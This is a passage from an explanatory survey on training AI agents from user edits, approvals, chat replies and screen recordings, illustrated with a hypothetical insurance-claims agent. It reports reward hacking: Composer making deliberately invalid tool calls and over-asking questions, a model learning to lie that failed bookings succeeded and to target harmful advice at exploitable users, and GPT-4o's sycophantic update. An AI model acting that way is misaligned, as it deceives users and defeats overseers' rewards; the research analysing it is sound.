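Here R* is the user's unstated standard, x is the prompt, y is the draft, ȳ is the edited text and y* is the best possible text. The term ξ allows for edits that fall short of α or make the text worse. If a draft letter is worth 4 points, the edited letter 7 and the best possible letter 10, the edit makes half of the possible improvement, so α is 0.5 and ξ can be 0.

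The team proves a limit on regret, which is the average shortfall between the model's drafts and the best possible ones:

average regret ≤ (average ξ + average ranking loss) / α

The ranking loss is the value lost when the model rates drafts above their improved versions. The limit holds because the model shows the draft it rates highest, so whenever an edit improves that draft, the model must have ranked the two texts wrongly. Once it stops making such mistakes, users can't be improving its drafts by much. Small edits still work, though an α of 0.1 makes the limit five times as loose as an α of 0.5. Bad edits are a more serious problem, because more data can reduce the ranking loss but not ξ.

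In the experiments, a language model trained for each task simulated the user, because paying people to edit drafts throughout training would have cost too much. In one version, the simulated user returned a text only slightly better than the draft. The team compared this with the usual method, in which a labeller picks the better of two drafts. GPT-4 rated summaries from the model trained on slight improvements better than those from the untrained model in 67 per cent of comparisons, against 56 per cent for the model trained on pairwise choices. For a general assistant, the figures were 59 and 54 per cent.

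The result hardly changed when the team let the simulated user return worse texts, even though more than a third of its edits to summaries made them worse by the end. This suggests that individual edits don't have to be reliable. But most of these errors arose because the simulated user could no longer improve on a good draft, whereas if every adjuster in a department misunderstood the same exclusion clause, their edits would agree and training would teach the model their mistake.

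### Turning edits into a written preference

A model can also use edits without being trained on them. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) assume that a user's edits follow from a preference that can be put into words, such as "bullet points, brief". Their framework, PRELUDE, has a language model infer a description of that preference from past edits and add it to the prompt.

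When a new document arrives, CIPHER, the method they tested, finds the most similar earlier documents and retrieves the preference stored with each. A language model combines these preferences into one description and writes a draft to fit it. If the user then makes substantial changes, the model compares the draft with the final text and stores a new explanation of what the user wanted. Otherwise, it stores the description it just used. The team measures changes by edit distance, the smallest number of tokens (words or parts of words) one must insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the final text.

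The descriptions have to depend on the situation. The simulated user, GPT-4, had a different hidden preference for each type of document, such as a playful style for news articles and question-and-answer form for film reviews. Two simpler methods that inferred one preference for everything led to more editing of summaries than no learning. CIPHER reduced the total edit distance over 200 documents by 31 per cent for summaries and 73 per cent for emails. Its total for summaries was still about 33,000, compared with 6,600 for a version that knew the true preferences.

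Three people also edited a small set of summaries. They made about twice as many changes to CIPHER's summaries as to those from the version that was given the preferences. However, the researchers had told them which preferences to follow, so the test doesn't show whether people's own edits are consistent enough to describe.

A written preference could be turned into a reward by making it a rubric criterion. If 50 edits suggested that adjusters want the payment in the first sentence, a model could propose this as a criterion for an adjuster to review. The edits would supply evidence about house rules, which model-written rubrics often lack. Gao and colleagues didn't test this use.

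### One edit as a target, a preference and a cost

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2025) points out that a single edit contains three kinds of feedback that researchers usually study separately. A developer can use the draft y and the edited text y′ as any of the three.

The policy learns to write the edited version, y′, itself by maximising the average of log π(y′ | x), where π(y′ | x) is the probability it gives to y′ for the input x.

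**Preference.** The policy learns to favour the edited text over the draft. The team uses Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which does this without a separate reward model, by maximising the average of

log σ( β log [π(y′ | x) / π_ref(y′ | x)] − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), π_ref is the model that wrote the drafts, and β controls how closely the policy stays to it. The value rises as the policy makes the edited text likelier and the draft less likely than they were under the old model.

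**Cost.** The edit distance c = Δ(y, y′) measures how much work the draft caused. A second model, f, learns to predict c from the prompt and the draft, and reinforcement learning then trains the policy to minimise

average of f(x, y) + β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The predictions of f may be wrong for unfamiliar drafts, so the team's theory replaces f with a pessimistic version, the highest cost consistent with the data.

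The guarantees for the first two uses depend on how people edit. The main assumption is a balance equation:

q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π*(y′ | x) / π*(y | x)

Here q is the probability that the user changes one text into the other, and π* is the ideal policy. If the ideal policy writes letter B three times as often as letter A, an adjuster must be three times as likely to change A into B as B into A. The theory also assumes that the user produces the best answer with probability at least γ, whatever the draft. These assumptions imply that one round of editing leaves at most a fraction 1 − γ of the gap between the drafts and the ideal, or 70 per cent if γ is 0.3.

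When people only partly correct a text, a model trained to copy the edited versions may keep the remaining flaws, however many edits it is trained on. Preference learning can avoid this because it requires the edited text to be better than the original, but not fully corrected. However, it needs logged texts that cover the range of answers the new policy might give.

A more basic assumption is that the ideal policy is the one that needs the least expected editing, subject to a penalty for moving away from the old model. A letter that adjusters never edit is therefore good by definition. Plain edit distance also doesn't measure how serious a correction is. Changing a payment from 900 to 9,000 may alter one or two tokens, while rewriting a greeting may alter ten.

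Misra and colleagues tested the methods on the same summary and email tasks as Gao and colleagues, again with a language model as the user. They collected 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails from each of two simulated users. One made every change its hidden preferences called for, while the other made only some each time. The trained policies then wrote drafts for the user that made every change. The table gives the average edit distance as a fraction of the draft's length, so lower is better.

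| How the policy learned | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Target text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Target text and preference together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choice among the three trained policies | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

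Copying the edited summaries helped a lot when the edits were thorough and hardly at all when they were partial, as the theory predicts. Preference learning worked better with partial edits, but with thorough edits it made the summaries worse than no training did. Combining the two methods cut the editing of summaries by more than three-quarters in the best case, but made almost no difference for emails with partial edits. The algorithm in the last row tries all three trained policies on new documents and increasingly uses the one whose output needs the least editing. It was never the best, but it avoided the worst failures, and an insurer could run it on ordinary edit logs.

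The results were similar when a different language model simulated the user in the final test. The preference-trained models tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, so the team trimmed the outputs of every method. The team didn't try reinforcement learning on the predicted cost because it was difficult to implement, so the use of edits that most resembles a reward signal is supported here by a proof but not by an experiment.

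### Cursor's coding agent

Real users provided the signal when Cursor extended its method to longer work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the training of Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code across a project. A programmer may accept such an edit and undo it an hour later, so acceptance is less informative than it is for a short suggestion. To compare versions of its agent software, Cursor uses the Keep Rate, the share of the agent's code still in the project after fixed intervals (Heule and Katz, *Continually improving our agent harness*). Cursor also has a language model read users' replies for signs of dissatisfaction.

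To train Composer, the company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, converts users' responses into rewards and updates the model. It then runs its benchmarks to check that nothing has become much worse, and releases the new version. The process takes about five hours. In a live comparison for Composer 1.5, the agent's edits persisted 2.28 per cent more often and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

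These are small improvements. Jackson and colleagues don't give the starting rates or margins of error, but if the changes are relative and 80 per cent of edits persisted before, for example, about 82 per cent did afterwards. Like the rewards, both measures depend on how users react, so they can't show whether the code contained fewer unnoticed bugs.

User behaviour hasn't replaced deliberate grading at Cursor either. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), that later version learned in simulated coding sessions, with rewards for correct and concise code. The developers added rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for habits such as leaving to-do items unfinished. They also watched for odd behaviour during training and added more rewards as problems appeared, such as when the model began writing long chains of reasoning into code comments. For the insurer,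 this suggests using approvals to refine an agent already trained with other graders.

### Two ways to avoid a bad reward

Composer learned to exploit loopholes in the rewards from real users. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which the agent made an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed command to read a file. Because a discarded example could never bring a negative reward, Composer began making invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

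Composer also learned to ask the user clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward came from the quality of its edits, so code it didn't write couldn't lower its reward. Clarifying questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never gave Composer a reason to stop asking them, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. The team noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function.

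Both tricks follow from the arithmetic of the Tab reward, where an action that earns zero is better than any action with a negative expected reward. Tab earned zero by making no suggestion, which Cursor wanted it to do more often. For Composer, the developers had accidentally created two such zero-reward actions. A claims agent might similarly avoid rejections by asking the adjuster for more information on every difficult claim instead of writing a letter.

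Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks easier to find. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want to get their work done and are less forgiving, so each attempt to cheat "essentially becomes a bug report". The argument has some merit, because a claims department would soon complain about an agent that only asked questions. But the recorded rewards didn't penalise either behaviour until engineers changed them. Somebody had to watch a measure outside the reward, such as the share of responses with edits, and work out why it was changing. Users are also unlikely to complain about a trick they enjoy or don't notice.

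### When users reward the wrong answer

Before Cursor published any of this, Williams, Carroll and colleagues had tested what happens when users reward harmful answers (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe.

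In one setting, users asked for help with a booking, and the booking tool returned an error they couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the error. Over repeated rounds of training, the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. The lie can fool anyone who can't see the tool's output, not just unusually vulnerable users. An AI claims agent rewarded by customer ratings could similarly learn to tell customers that a payment has gone out when the transfer has failed.

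In another setting, users discussed personal problems, and only some users gave high ratings to advice that encouraged harmful behaviour. Even when only 2 per cent of users did so, the model learned to recognise them from hints in their background descriptions and gave the harmful advice mainly to them. This could easily go unnoticed in an average rating or a small sample of conversations.

Safety measures helped only partly. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, so it looked safer than it was. Using an LLM judge to remove bad conversations from the training data worked better, though in some settings the model then learned subtler manipulation. The researchers designed the simulated users to be exploitable, so the experiments show what training can do with such feedback but give little evidence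 of how common it is.

A milder version happened in a real product the following year. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It calls this an early assessment, and it didn't measure the effect of the ratings separately.

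Before release, a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Automated tests of its behaviour also looked good, but some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive user data, and later called this the wrong decision. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

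This episode partly supports Cursor's argument, since problems became clear within days of real use. But the trial also involved real users, and their approval helped get the model released. A programmer finds out quickly when code fails, whereas someone who receives flattering advice may be pleased with it for months. Claim letters fall between the two, because an adjuster will notice a missing claim number at once, but a wrong explanation of the exclusion may come to light only if the customer appeals.

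### Approvals from people who didn't look

A bad output can win approval without flattery, because checking is tedious and a busy reviewer may skip it. Citing Cursor's usage data, Gergely reports in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that the share of developers who let agents commit code without a manual step rose from 10 to about 40 per cent in a month. The rise coincided with the release of two stronger models, so it may have been a sensible response to better code. The data show that people checked less, but not how many errors got through. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025), a study of Cursor's effect on software projects, also raises the possibility that review becomes less rigorous when agents change many files at once.

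Unread approvals do limited harm if they are spread evenly across good and bad letters. If adjusters approve half of all letters without reading them and judge the rest correctly, they will approve every good letter and half of the bad ones. Good letters still earn more reward on average, though the difference is smaller than it should be, and more data can make up for the noise.

The harm is greater when a letter's appearance determines whether anyone reads it. Suppose adjusters read every rough-looking letter but only one in five polished ones. They would approve a polished letter with the wrong sum 80 per cent of the time. They might approve a correct but awkwardly written letter without edits only half the time, because they would often improve the wording. Under Cursor's example reward, the wrong letter would receive 0.55 on average and the correct one 0.25. Training would then make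 the letters look more trustworthy without making them more accurate, and adjusters would read even fewer of them. The Keep Rate has the same weakness, since code that nobody reads also stays in the project.

Approval also depends on who is reviewing. A study that Cursor describes found that junior developers more readily accept Tab's suggestions, while senior developers more readily accept an agent's edits. Acceptance depended partly on each user's threshold for applying generated code. If one adjuster approves 95 per cent of drafts and another 60 per cent, an approval from the first is weaker evidence that a draft is good. The insurer could subtract each adjuster's usual approval rate from the reward, as long as the stricter adjuster isn't approving fewer drafts just because they handle harder claims.

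The effect of an unread letter depends on the training method. If an adjuster sends a letter without reading it, a model that learns from target texts copies it as though the adjuster had written it, and a cost model records the best possible score. A preference method learns nothing from it, because the draft and the final text are identical and the two terms in the DPO formula cancel. If the adjuster fixes the greeting but overlooks a wrong sum, the sum appears in both texts and has little effect on the comparison. For a busy department, learning preferences from edited letters therefore looks safer than rewarding every approval. To estimate how many untouched letters were wrong, the insurer would still need someone to read a random sample of them carefully.

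## Replies, corrections and tool results as rewards

An adjuster who works with a claims agent in a chat window often says what is wrong before there is a letter to approve or edit. The agent's tools also return results, such as a contract or an error message. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) call whatever follows an agent's action a next-state signal. They treat it as evidence about the action and train the agent on it during ordinary use.

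A reply can be more informative than an approval. "That's the excess from last year's contract" identifies the mistake, and the adjuster would have typed it anyway. (The excess is the part of a loss that the customer pays.) But software has to work out what each reply means, and researchers who have studied replies in real conversations disagree about how much such replies can improve a model.

### From a reply to a reward

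OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that can work with the files on its user's computer. OpenClaw-RL runs the assistant's model on a server and records each action and the state that follows it. It trains the model in the background, so users don't have to wait.

A judge model sees the action and the next state, then votes +1, 0 or −1. Under its instructions, it votes +1 if the user says thanks or moves on, or if a tool returns a result without an error. It votes −1 if the user asks to redo or change something, or if the agent caused an error, and 0 if the next state is ambiguous. The system can collect several votes and take the majority. Like a process reward model, the judge scores single steps, but it doesn't need a known final answer or human step labels.

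The judge also decides whether the next state contains anything that would have improved the action. If it does, the judge writes a hint of one to three sentences. The system adds the hint to the original request and shows both to the same model, which now acts as a teacher. The teacher goes through the reply that the agent already wrote and, at each point, gives its probabilities for the next token. Training moves the policy towards these probabilities without showing it the hint, so that next time it should behave as if it had been given the hint.

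Almost every action gets a vote, but only some next states contain a correction. "Thanks, looks good" supports a vote of +1 and no hint. Wang and colleagues therefore add the two signals together. For token i of the reply, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

L_i = w_RL × L_i^GRPO + w_OPD × L_i^OPD

where both weights are 1 by default. OPD stands for on-policy distillation, the name for learning from a teacher's probabilities on the policy's own output. Leaving out the limits on the size of an update, the two parts are

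L_i^GRPO = −r × ρ(y_i)

L_i^OPD = −sum over v of A_v × ρ(v)

A_v = w_v × clip( log π(v | request and hint) − log π(v | request), −C, +C )

Here r is the majority vote, y_i is the token the agent wrote, and ρ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the agent wrote the reply. The sum covers the policy's k most likely tokens at that point. The weight w_v is the policy's probability for token v, rescaled so that the k weights add up to 1. The clip function caps any difference larger than C at C. In the tests with OpenClaw, k was 4 and C was 1.

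A live user sees only one reply, so GRPO has no group of outputs to compare, and the judge's vote serves as the advantage. A lenient judge therefore does more harm than in ordinary GRPO, because if it votes +1 for nearly every reply, training makes nearly everything the agent writes more likely.

### "You should have checked the file first"

Wang and colleagues use this sentence as an example of a reply that contains both a verdict and a correction. Suppose an adjuster asks which excess applies to a claim, the agent answers "The excess is £250" without opening the contract, and the adjuster replies with that sentence. The three votes are −1, −1 and 0, so r is −1. The judge also writes the hint "Open the contract before stating the excess."

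At the first token, the agent could have started either an answer or a command to open the file. Suppose the policy gave these options probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, and gave two other tokens 0.1 each. With the hint, the teacher gives 0.15 to answering and 0.70 to opening the file. The differences in log probability are −1.39 and +1.25, which the clip limits to −1 and +1. Multiplying these by the policy's probabilities gives −0.6 for answering and +0.2 for opening the file.

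The vote adds another −1 for the token the agent wrote. Answering at once therefore gets a total push of −1.6, and opening the file gets +0.2. The vote also applies −1 to every later token in the reply, including harmless ones such as "the" and "is". The hint is more specific than the vote, because it changes the teacher's probabilities most at the tokens it is relevant to.

If opening the file had not been among the policy's four most likely tokens, the hint couldn't have directly raised its probability, so the distillation works best for behaviour that the policy is already reasonably likely to produce.

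A poor hint can pull the teacher's predictions far from the policy's and make training unstable. The system therefore generates three hints and picks the one under which the teacher's top four tokens overlap most with the policy's. In a test, a 32-billion-parameter policy needed 12.5 sessions to learn its users' preferences with selected hints, 16.1 with randomly chosen hints and 15.8 with votes alone, so random hints didn't help. But overlap doesn't measure whether a hint is right. A hint that changes nothing would produce perfect overlap, so the rule may favour bland hints over useful ones.

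### Adaptation in about ten sessions

In the main experiment, the language model Qwen3-32B played three simulated users. A student wanted homework that didn't look as if an AI had written it, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The tasks were maths problems from GSM8K. The policy had four billion parameters, and the same model served as the judge.

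Each session began with a standard request that didn't mention the user's preference. Wang and colleagues counted how many sessions passed before the agent's first response met the preference in three consecutive sessions. They compared their method with Mem0 and Cognee, which store information from earlier sessions and add it to the prompt instead of changing the model. The table gives averages over the three users and five runs.

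| Method | Sessions, one model shared by all three users | Sessions, a separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Votes alone | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints alone | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

The combined method needed about 10.3 sessions when the users shared a model. With separate models it was no faster than storing notes, although the setup used eight GPUs. Its advantage is that, unlike notes, it doesn't lengthen every later prompt. The three users also wanted compatible things, whereas two adjusters who wanted opposite things from the same kind of letter would send a shared model contradictory rewards.

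Simple rules decided whether a response met a preference. The student's rule checked for features such as bold text and numbered lists, the assistant's required at least 100 tokens, and the teacher's checked for phrases such as "well done!". During training, one comment changed from "Correct answer: 189 hours" to several sentences of praise, including "Brilliant work!" and a string of emoji. The new comment meets the teacher's rule, but a real teacher might find it excessive.

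The simulated users also couldn't correct facts. The teaching assistant and the teacher were told they knew nothing about the homework's content and should give only general directions, such as asking for more detail. The student couldn't solve the problems either. So the ten sessions show that an agent can quickly pick up a stated preference about style, but not how many sessions it would need to learn which exclusion applies to a slow leak, or whether real adjusters would express themselves clearly enough.

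*UserRL* (2025), a framework for training agents through conversation with simulated users, reports that its models transferred well to other simulated users and to real users "in certain evaluations". It also found that scoring whole conversations worked better than giving different turns finely graded rewards, which is a reason to test turn-by-turn votes before relying on them.

Wang and colleagues also tried step votes on tasks with checkable outcomes, adding each step's average vote to the reward for the final result. An agent that used tools to solve competition mathematics reached an accuracy of 0.25, compared with 0.19 when only the outcome was rewarded. An agent operating a graphical interface reached 0.33 instead of 0.31 on its training tasks. Both tests used the votes alongside a known outcome, so they don't show that votes could replace one.

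### Two ways to learn from conversation logs

OpenClaw-RL needs a judge to turn each reply into a vote and a hint. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, leave out the judge. They show the model the user's whole next message and compare its probabilities with and without it:

A_i = log [ π(y_i | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(y_i | x, earlier tokens) ]

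where x is the conversation so far, y_i is a token of the model's response and o is the user's next message. In their example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, gets "YES, water is wet", and complains. Knowing about the complaint, the model finds the extra words less likely, so training discourages them. If the next message is an unrelated sum, the probabilities hardly change and neither does the model.

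The team trained several small models on about 14,000 real conversations with ChatGPT models, taken from WildFeedback. This dataset is a subset of roughly 3 per cent of the WildChat collection, chosen to favour conversations with signs of feedback. An eight-billion-parameter model improved on all five main tests. Its win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 49.3 to 51.9 per cent, and its score on IFEval, where programs check whether the model followed instructions, rose from 83.9 to 85.0. A four-billion-parameter model gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 points on a test of hard prompts, mostly mathematics and coding.

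Selecting the conversations improved the results. With a random sample of WildChat of the same size, the larger model's AlpacaEval win rate reached only 50.7 per cent, and its score on the hard prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4 instead of rising to 15.5. The changes are small, but they suggest that an insurer shouldn't train on everything its adjusters type.

In a separate test with simulated users, the judge preferred the trained model to the original more than 85 per cent of the time after only 50 interactions. When the user's preference flipped after 250 interactions, the model soon reversed its behaviour. Such fast adaptation is useful if the insurer changes its house style, but a few mistaken adjusters could undo a correct habit just as fast. The team shows that, under idealised assumptions, the method maximises the unstated reward of whoever is talking to the model. The team also warns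 that the method can't distinguish good feedback from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) turns users' replies into preference pairs. The model rewrites its response to address the user's complaint, and DPO, the preference method described earlier for edits, trains it to prefer the rewrite to the original. The system also summarises each user's past conversations in a short "persona", so the model can learn that one user likes statistics and another likes brevity. When a request drew no complaint, an existing reward model uses the persona to rank 64 candidate responses, and the best and worst become the pair.

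GPT-4o classified 26.5 per cent of the user messages in WildChat as renewed attempts at a request that included feedback, and only 1.25 per cent as praise. After the fifth turn, the share of renewed attempts with feedback was 83 per cent. Users therefore complain often but rarely say when they are satisfied. When a user doesn't reply, a developer can't tell whether they liked the answer or stopped reading.

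The version that used the persona-reading reward model scored highest on AlpacaEval, at 77.9 per cent. The version that used complaints raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5 to 31.8 per cent, but the complaints in that experiment came from simulated users who identified the incorrect step in a solution. Jin and colleagues built these simulated users from PRM800K, so replies that seemed to need no labelling relied on that dataset's human step labels.

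In both projects, most of the real users were reacting to ChatGPT's answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained directly on those answers, while Jin and colleagues had a Llama model write replacements. Neither test on real conversations shows what happens when users repeatedly correct the model being trained and then reply to its updated version.

### Deciding what a reply means

A person still has to write the judge's instructions, and small choices in them can reward the wrong behaviour. The OpenClaw-RL judge must treat every request for a change as a complaint, so if an adjuster writes "the customer has moved, so use the new address", a correct letter gets −1. Treating such requests as neutral would avoid this but miss real complaints that the adjuster phrased politely.

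Tool results need interpretation too. A failed test or an error message is good evidence that something went wrong. But the judge is also instructed to take a successful tool result to mean that the action worked, and a claims system can return the wrong customer's contract without any error. An agent could learn to make extra lookups because they nearly always succeed. The program checks described earlier, such as matching policy numbers in each tool's output, would help.

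People then have to check whether the judge interprets replies correctly. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 real conversations. Two of them agreed well on whether a message contained feedback (kappa 0.70). When GPT-4o-mini did the same, it found only 36 per cent of the feedback, and 61 per cent of the messages it flagged contained feedback. Newer models probably do better, but the insurer would have to label some of its own conversations to know.

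Kleine Buening and colleagues don't have to write a judge, but their model still has to interpret the reply. If it misunderstands "that's the old excess", it will change the wrong words, and an adjuster will have no vote or written hint to inspect. Their token-by-token values can show which words the reply affected, but a claims specialist would find a one-sentence hint much easier to check.

### Informative about users, noisy for training

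Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of complaints improves a model. They used WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chats in which people are mostly comparing models. Feedback was common in both. In the WildChat conversations they labelled by hand, 85 of 86 user messages from the fifth turn onward contained feedback.

Praise turned out to be a risky reward. In the LMSYS data, the requests that led to praise were on average less specific and less demanding than randomly chosen ones. Many came from users who were trying to get the model to break its safety rules and encouraged it when it complied. Liu and colleagues tried a training method that promotes praised responses and suppresses criticised ones. It lowered one model's score on a test of difficult requests from 26.0 to 21.3 with LMSYS data and to 24.3 with WildChat data.

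They therefore concentrated on complaints. GPT-4o-mini wrote a new answer to each request whose first answer had drawn a complaint, using either the request alone or the request, the first answer and the complaint. The team then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate 20,000 such answers. It tested them on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 longer, more complex requests from WildBench. These are the results with WildChat data.

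| Answers used for training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| To random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| To requests that drew complaints, written without them | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| To requests that drew complaints, written with them | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

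Using the complaints gave the best results on MT-Bench but clearly lowered scores on WildBench. With LMSYS data, using the complaints again lowered both models' WildBench scores and raised only Vicuna's score on MT-Bench. Most of Mistral's improvement over no training came from imitating a stronger model, regardless of what the users had said.

Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, so a model trained to guess unspoken wishes follows those requests less closely. This is plausible because a complaint often adds a requirement. Suppose an adjuster asks for a letter and then says this customer needs it in Welsh. If training pairs the original request with the Welsh letter, the model learns to write in Welsh when nobody has asked for it. *Implicit User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, an earlier version of the study, adds that the usefulness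 of feedback depends largely on the quality of the user's first request.

The team also had a reward model compare the new answers directly. On LMSYS requests, the answer written with the complaint beat the one written without it 19 per cent of the time when the reward model was given only the original request, and 48 per cent when it was also given the complaint. For WildChat, the figures were 9 and 44 per cent. Hiding the complaint from the reward model thus explains much of the poor result, but even when the reward model was given the complaint, the answers written with it won less than half the time.

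### Corrections that a judge overlooks

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the feedback is useful but the usual evaluation hides its benefit. They had Gemini-3-Flash, which they call large, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B revise answers with and without the user's feedback. A stronger model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, first saw the feedback and decided whether each revision addressed it. It then compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback and picked the better one.

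On 1,000 cases from real conversations, feedback raised the share of issues fixed from 70 to 89 per cent for the large model and from 26 to 53 per cent for the small one. But when the judge compared the large model's revisions directly, it preferred the one made without feedback in 55 per cent of cases and the one made with feedback in 33 per cent; the rest were ties.

A judge can be right to prefer the uninformed revision if both revisions fix the problem. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore looked only at cases where the informed revision had fixed the problem and the uninformed one had not. The judge still chose the informed revision in 34 per cent of 215 cases for the large model and 54 per cent of 274 for the small one.

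The reply is only partly convincing for real conversations, because the judge counted a revision as a fix if it did what the feedback asked. The informed model had in effect been given the judging criteria. If an adjuster wrongly insisted that the excess was £500, changing it to £500 would count as a fix. The increases of 19 and 27 points show that models can follow feedback, but not that the answers improved.

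The judge's decisions about fixes also agreed poorly with a human check. Kappa was 0.24 on 63 real cases, so some of the 215 and 274 cases were probably in the wrong group. Restricting the comparison to cases where the informed revision should win raised the judge's preference for it only from 32.5 to 34.0 per cent for the large model, but from 35 to 54 per cent for the small model. For the large model, the judge may have overlooked real corrections, or the label "fixed" may have been a poor guide to which answer was better. The small model's increase suggests that the label had some meaning there.

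A second experiment avoids most of these problems. The team took answers to 500 difficult prompts and had a model plant an error in each answer in four different ways, producing 2,000 faulty answers. In one example, a database command that should delete inactive accounts loses its condition and deletes every account. The model that planted the error also wrote the feedback, so the feedback described a known fault. This feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 86.3 to 95.6 per cent for the large model and from 49.2 to 80.8 per cent for the small one. Here the judge's decisions about fixes agreed well with the human check (kappa 0.81).

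The judge still missed many of these corrections. When only the large model's informed revision had fixed the error, the judge chose that revision in 54.6 per cent of cases. The figure was 80.9 per cent for the small model, presumably because a strong judge can more easily spot errors that a small model cannot fix alone. To test this, the team had Gemini-3-Flash judge the small model's revisions. It chose the corrected answer for 87.7 per cent of the errors it could fix without help, and for 72.2 per cent of those it could fix only with feedback.

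Don-Yehiya and colleagues speculate that user feedback contains information that isn't in the model's weights. Their data suggest a simpler explanation for the results with planted errors. The judge chose the original answer over its corrupted copy at least 96 per cent of the time, so it could usually recognise the error when almost nothing else differed. Revisions made without feedback changed the style more, which may have made the error harder for the judge to detect. Real corrections could still contain new information, such as what a customer said on the phone.

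The team also had to filter the real feedback before testing it. A model classified only 47.9 per cent of it as feedback that would improve the answer for everyone who asked the same question, and the rest as personal, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan. A human reviewer agreed with 86 per cent of a sample of these classifications. The amount of personal feedback supports part of Liu and colleagues' case, since an organisation that trained one shared model on raw complaints would be teaching it many individual wishes. For the insurer, somebody would have to decide whether "mention the appeal deadline first" is a rule for all letters or one adjuster's habit.

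In their reply, Don-Yehiya and colleagues test revisions and don't train a model, although they expect the benefit to carry over to training. Liu and colleagues did train models and found lower WildBench scores, but a language model graded that test too. It may have undervalued real corrections, though nobody has shown that this explains the drop. Kleine Buening and colleagues report gains of about one point or less on tests with checkable answers, which avoid this problem. Liu and colleagues' training would be worth repeating on tasks where a program or a specialist can tell whether the corrected error is gone.

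The result on planted errors is the more worrying one for graders that use no human input. If a policy can't find an error by itself, a judge of similar ability is also more likely to miss it. Training can then reward the error, and more votes from the same judge won't help if it misses the error consistently.

Turning the adjuster's correction into a criterion, as with preferences inferred from edits, would give the judge a specific error to check for. The judge in this study checked planted errors reliably when it had the feedback. But it agreed only weakly with people on real feedback, which suggests that some of these verdicts would still need a human check.

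The same weakness could affect the filter that Jin and colleagues use to remove bad feedback, which discards a rewrite when a reward model scores it below the original answer. The filter protects training from harmful complaints, but it could also discard good corrections that the reward model wrongly scores lower. An insurer using such a filter should have an adjuster read some of the discarded rewrites as well as the accepted ones.

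## Recording ordinary work as training data

Approvals, edits and replies all respond to something an agent has already done. An insurer could also record its adjusters settling claims themselves, before it has an agent worth correcting. Background software would save what appears on the screen and what the adjuster clicks and types, without any extra work from the adjuster. Developers already train computer-use agents, which operate ordinary software by mouse and keyboard, partly on such recordings. But most of the people recorded were paid specifically to make the recordings, and the recordings don't include a grade for the work they show.

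### From screen video to training example

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the whole process in *OPENCUA* and have released their tools and data. Their recorder, AgentNet Tool, runs on a person's own computer. It saves a video of the screen, the mouse and keyboard signals, and the accessibility tree, which is a structured description of the buttons, text fields and other on-screen elements. A document appears in the recording only to the extent that the person opens it, so a developer who wants an agent to retry the task also needs the files.

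One task can produce thousands of mouse and keyboard events, so software first reduces them to a short list of actions. It keeps only the start and end of each mouse movement, joins key presses into text, and records combinations such as Ctrl+C as single shortcuts. In a recording of work on a claim, hundreds of events might become "click the amount field" and "type 900".

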